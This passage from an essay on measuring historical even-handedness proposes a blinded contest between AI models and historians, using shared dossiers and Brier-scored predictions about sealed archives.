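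The joint textbook commissions suggest a better procedure. Historians from each side would write their own side's narrative, and historians from the other side would mark any factual claim they considered false. Outside specialists would check the marked claims against the documents. The narratives would keep their different plots but no longer contain claims that the other side could show to be false. Any third position with serious support would get its own narrative.

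### What history benchmarks measure

Tests of historical skill have problems that a test of even-handedness would share. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, reviews five history benchmarks. Some suggest that models perform like experts, while others show dramatic failures. Scores collapsed as tests moved from multiple choice to open answers, from Western to global history, and from contaminated questions, which the model may have met in its training text, perhaps with the answer, to uncontaminated ones.

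Hutchinson concludes that the best models cannot do historical reasoning. He submitted the review in November 2025, so his conclusion is about models that are now more than a year old and should not be applied to current ones. The newer test by Gao and colleagues also predates today's best models.

Hutchinson's findings about test design have held up better. Contamination, where test material appears in a model's training data, makes even-handedness especially hard to measure, because a model can reproduce a balanced comparison from that data as easily as a date. Suppose a researcher gives a model Bonnifield's and Worster's books and asks for a synthesis. A good answer might show that the model can weigh rival histories, or only that its training data included Cronon's comparison of the two books. A historian of the American West would also know Cronon's comparison, but the researcher could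 ask the historian about it.

Open questions also matter because a multiple-choice test would probably make models look fairer than they are. In the study of disputed inventions, models omitted rivals more often when the question didn't name two claimants.

### Predicting what sealed archives will show

Historians can avoid both contamination and arguments over reference narratives by making predictions about documents that nobody in the contest has read. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls these predictions retrodictions. It proposes several ways to test them, including tournaments, but reports no results.

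They argue that historians already make retrodictions, usually without saying so. One historian concluded that the dispute over Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively ended in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt grew close. He had no direct evidence for this, so his conclusion was in effect a prediction about what the records would contain. Later archival work showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades, and they remain unpaid.

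In a tournament, the organisers would collect recently released documents that the participants have not seen. They would describe the background to each document and ask participants what it shows. Participants would explain their reasoning and say how confident they are. Tetlock's approach to forecasting grew out of similar contests in the 1980s and 1990s, which produced nearly 30,000 predictions about world events.

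Gill and colleagues recommend recording confidence but don't set out a scoring rule. The usual one for forecasts is the Brier score. If p is the probability that someone gives a statement, and o is 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if it is false, then for n statements:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

A perfect Brier score is zero, and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. Suppose a historian from country A and a model both make predictions about the contents of a sealed file on a border war between A and B.

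| Statement about the war | Unfavourable to | Historian from A | Model | What the file shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planned to attack first | A | 60% | 60% | True |
| A's generals ordered the shelling of a town | A | 10% | 40% | False |
| B's troops crossed the border before the war | B | 90% | 60% | True |
| B's government rejected a ceasefire | B | 40% | 40% | False |

The historian was more accurate than the model. The historian's squared errors were 0.16, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.16, which average to a Brier score of 0.085. The model's were all 0.16, so its Brier score was 0.16.

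The historian also leaned towards A. Half of the statements unfavourable to A were true, but the historian gave them an average probability of 35 per cent. Half of those unfavourable to B were true as well, and they got 65 per cent. The lean towards A is the overestimate of B's faults minus the overestimate of A's:

lean towards A = (0.65 − 0.5) − (0.35 − 0.5) = 0.30

The model's lean is zero, since it gave both groups an average of 50 per cent. In this made-up case, the model is more even-handed, but the historian knows more. Someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would also have no lean, so the lean score should be read alongside the score for knowledge. Mr Justice Gray reasoned similarly when he considered which side Irving's mistakes favoured as well as how many there were.

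Four statements are far too few to judge anyone. A real test would need dozens, with equal numbers unfavourable to each side.

Critics may say that the past is too irregular to predict, or that success in one case reveals nothing about the next, but Gill and colleagues reply that nobody knows this yet and that a tournament would be a way to find out. Some historians say they already revise their work when new evidence appears. Gill and colleagues answer that such revisions are fairly rare and often implicit, so the profession learns little from its mistakes. Gill and colleagues don't expect impressive scores. In one forecasting contest about the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, social scientists predicted trends such as depression and political polarisation no better than a sample of ordinary Americans.

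In earlier forecasting research, people who relied on one big theory did no better than random guessing, while those who combined several ideas did slightly better. Gill and colleagues want to know whether the same is true of predictions about the past, and mention the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm, whose critics thought his politics clouded his judgment. If committed historians predicted the contents of archives as well as detached ones did, a model's detachment would be less of an advantage in writing history than its admirers suppose.

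The method has limits that better scoring can't remove. Wars destroy archives, some officials write nothing down, and a government may release only the files that suit it. Even a file that shows who fired first may not settle whether the war was a tragedy or a liberation.

### A design for a fair contest

A fair comparison of models and historians would combine these measures and set the rules in advance. The organisers should start with a dispute on which a government is due to open relevant files, since the sealed documents are the hardest part to arrange. Britain's National Archives holds back many government documents for twenty years, and researchers often know that a file exists before they can read it. A little-discussed dispute is better than a famous one, because models and historians are less likely to draw on someone else's synthesis of it.

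Historians from both sides would then agree on a dossier of perhaps 30 documents, with translations and notes on where each came from. Gill and colleagues recommend this kind of adversarial collaboration, in which rivals agree on the terms of a test before they know the result. The dossier should include traps, such as one claim copied into several documents, an official denial contradicted by a private report, and testimony in which a witness admits something that embarrasses his own side. Before anyone writes an account, outside specialists would record how strongly the dossier supports each main factual claim.

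The human writers should include a dozen historians from each country and a dozen from elsewhere. Some would work alone and others in pairs, with one from each country, because a lone historian is a weaker standard than a joint commission. They would all have several weeks and could reread the documents. The models should come from developers in different countries, and the organisers should publish the exact settings and instructions. Another group of historians would work with a model, because many historians would use one that way.

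Every writer would produce 1,500 words from the same dossier, without searching for other material. Each historian would receive the documents in one random order. Each model would receive them in many orders and in both languages, with enough repeated runs to separate swing from chance. The organisers couldn't measure an individual historian's swing this way, because a historian can read the dossier for the first time only once. They could compare historians who began with A's documents with those who began with B's, but differences between people would make this less precise. If A's share varied between historians with a standard deviation of 0.15, the averages of two groups of twelve would have to differ by about 0.12 to be distinguishable from chance.

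The models could repeat the task with web search, and the historians with libraries and archives. The results should stay separate from those for the fixed dossier, so that finding good sources doesn't make up for weighing them badly, or the reverse.

Readers must not know who wrote each text. An editor would give all the texts the same layout and spelling without changing their arguments. Readers from each country would rate how well a text states their side's case, while specialists would mark errors, missing attributions and softened facts. Each reader would get the texts in a different order, because order can affect readers' ratings too. At the end, readers would guess whether a person or a model wrote each text. If most guess correctly, the blinding has failed, and the ratings may reflect what people think of AI.

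Judge models could also mark every text, but only to check whether this cheaper marking agrees with the readers. The organisers shouldn't combine the scores into one number, since a text can be close to the sources but far from the evidence. They should say beforehand what would count as a win. A reasonable rule is that a model wins if its texts are closer to the evidence than the typical historian's and at least as acceptable to the side that likes them least. A stronger claim would require beating the mixed pairs as well.

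Before the archive opens, every writer would also give probabilities for some 40 statements about the sealed file, half unfavourable to one side and half to the other. The organisers would lock away these probabilities, along with copies of the models if the developers allow it, and calculate the Brier scores and leans once the file is public. Gill and colleagues' version, which uses documents already released, would give quicker results, but those documents might be in a model's training text.

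The organisers would need to repeat the contest on perhaps ten disputes and treat each dispute as a single observation, because even a thousand syntheses of one border war are evidence only about that war. They should include some disputes where the evidence clearly favours one side, and a few about parties that have no government or archive of their own. They should also keep each dossier private until its contest is over, because once the documents and the best syntheses are online, later models will be trained on them.
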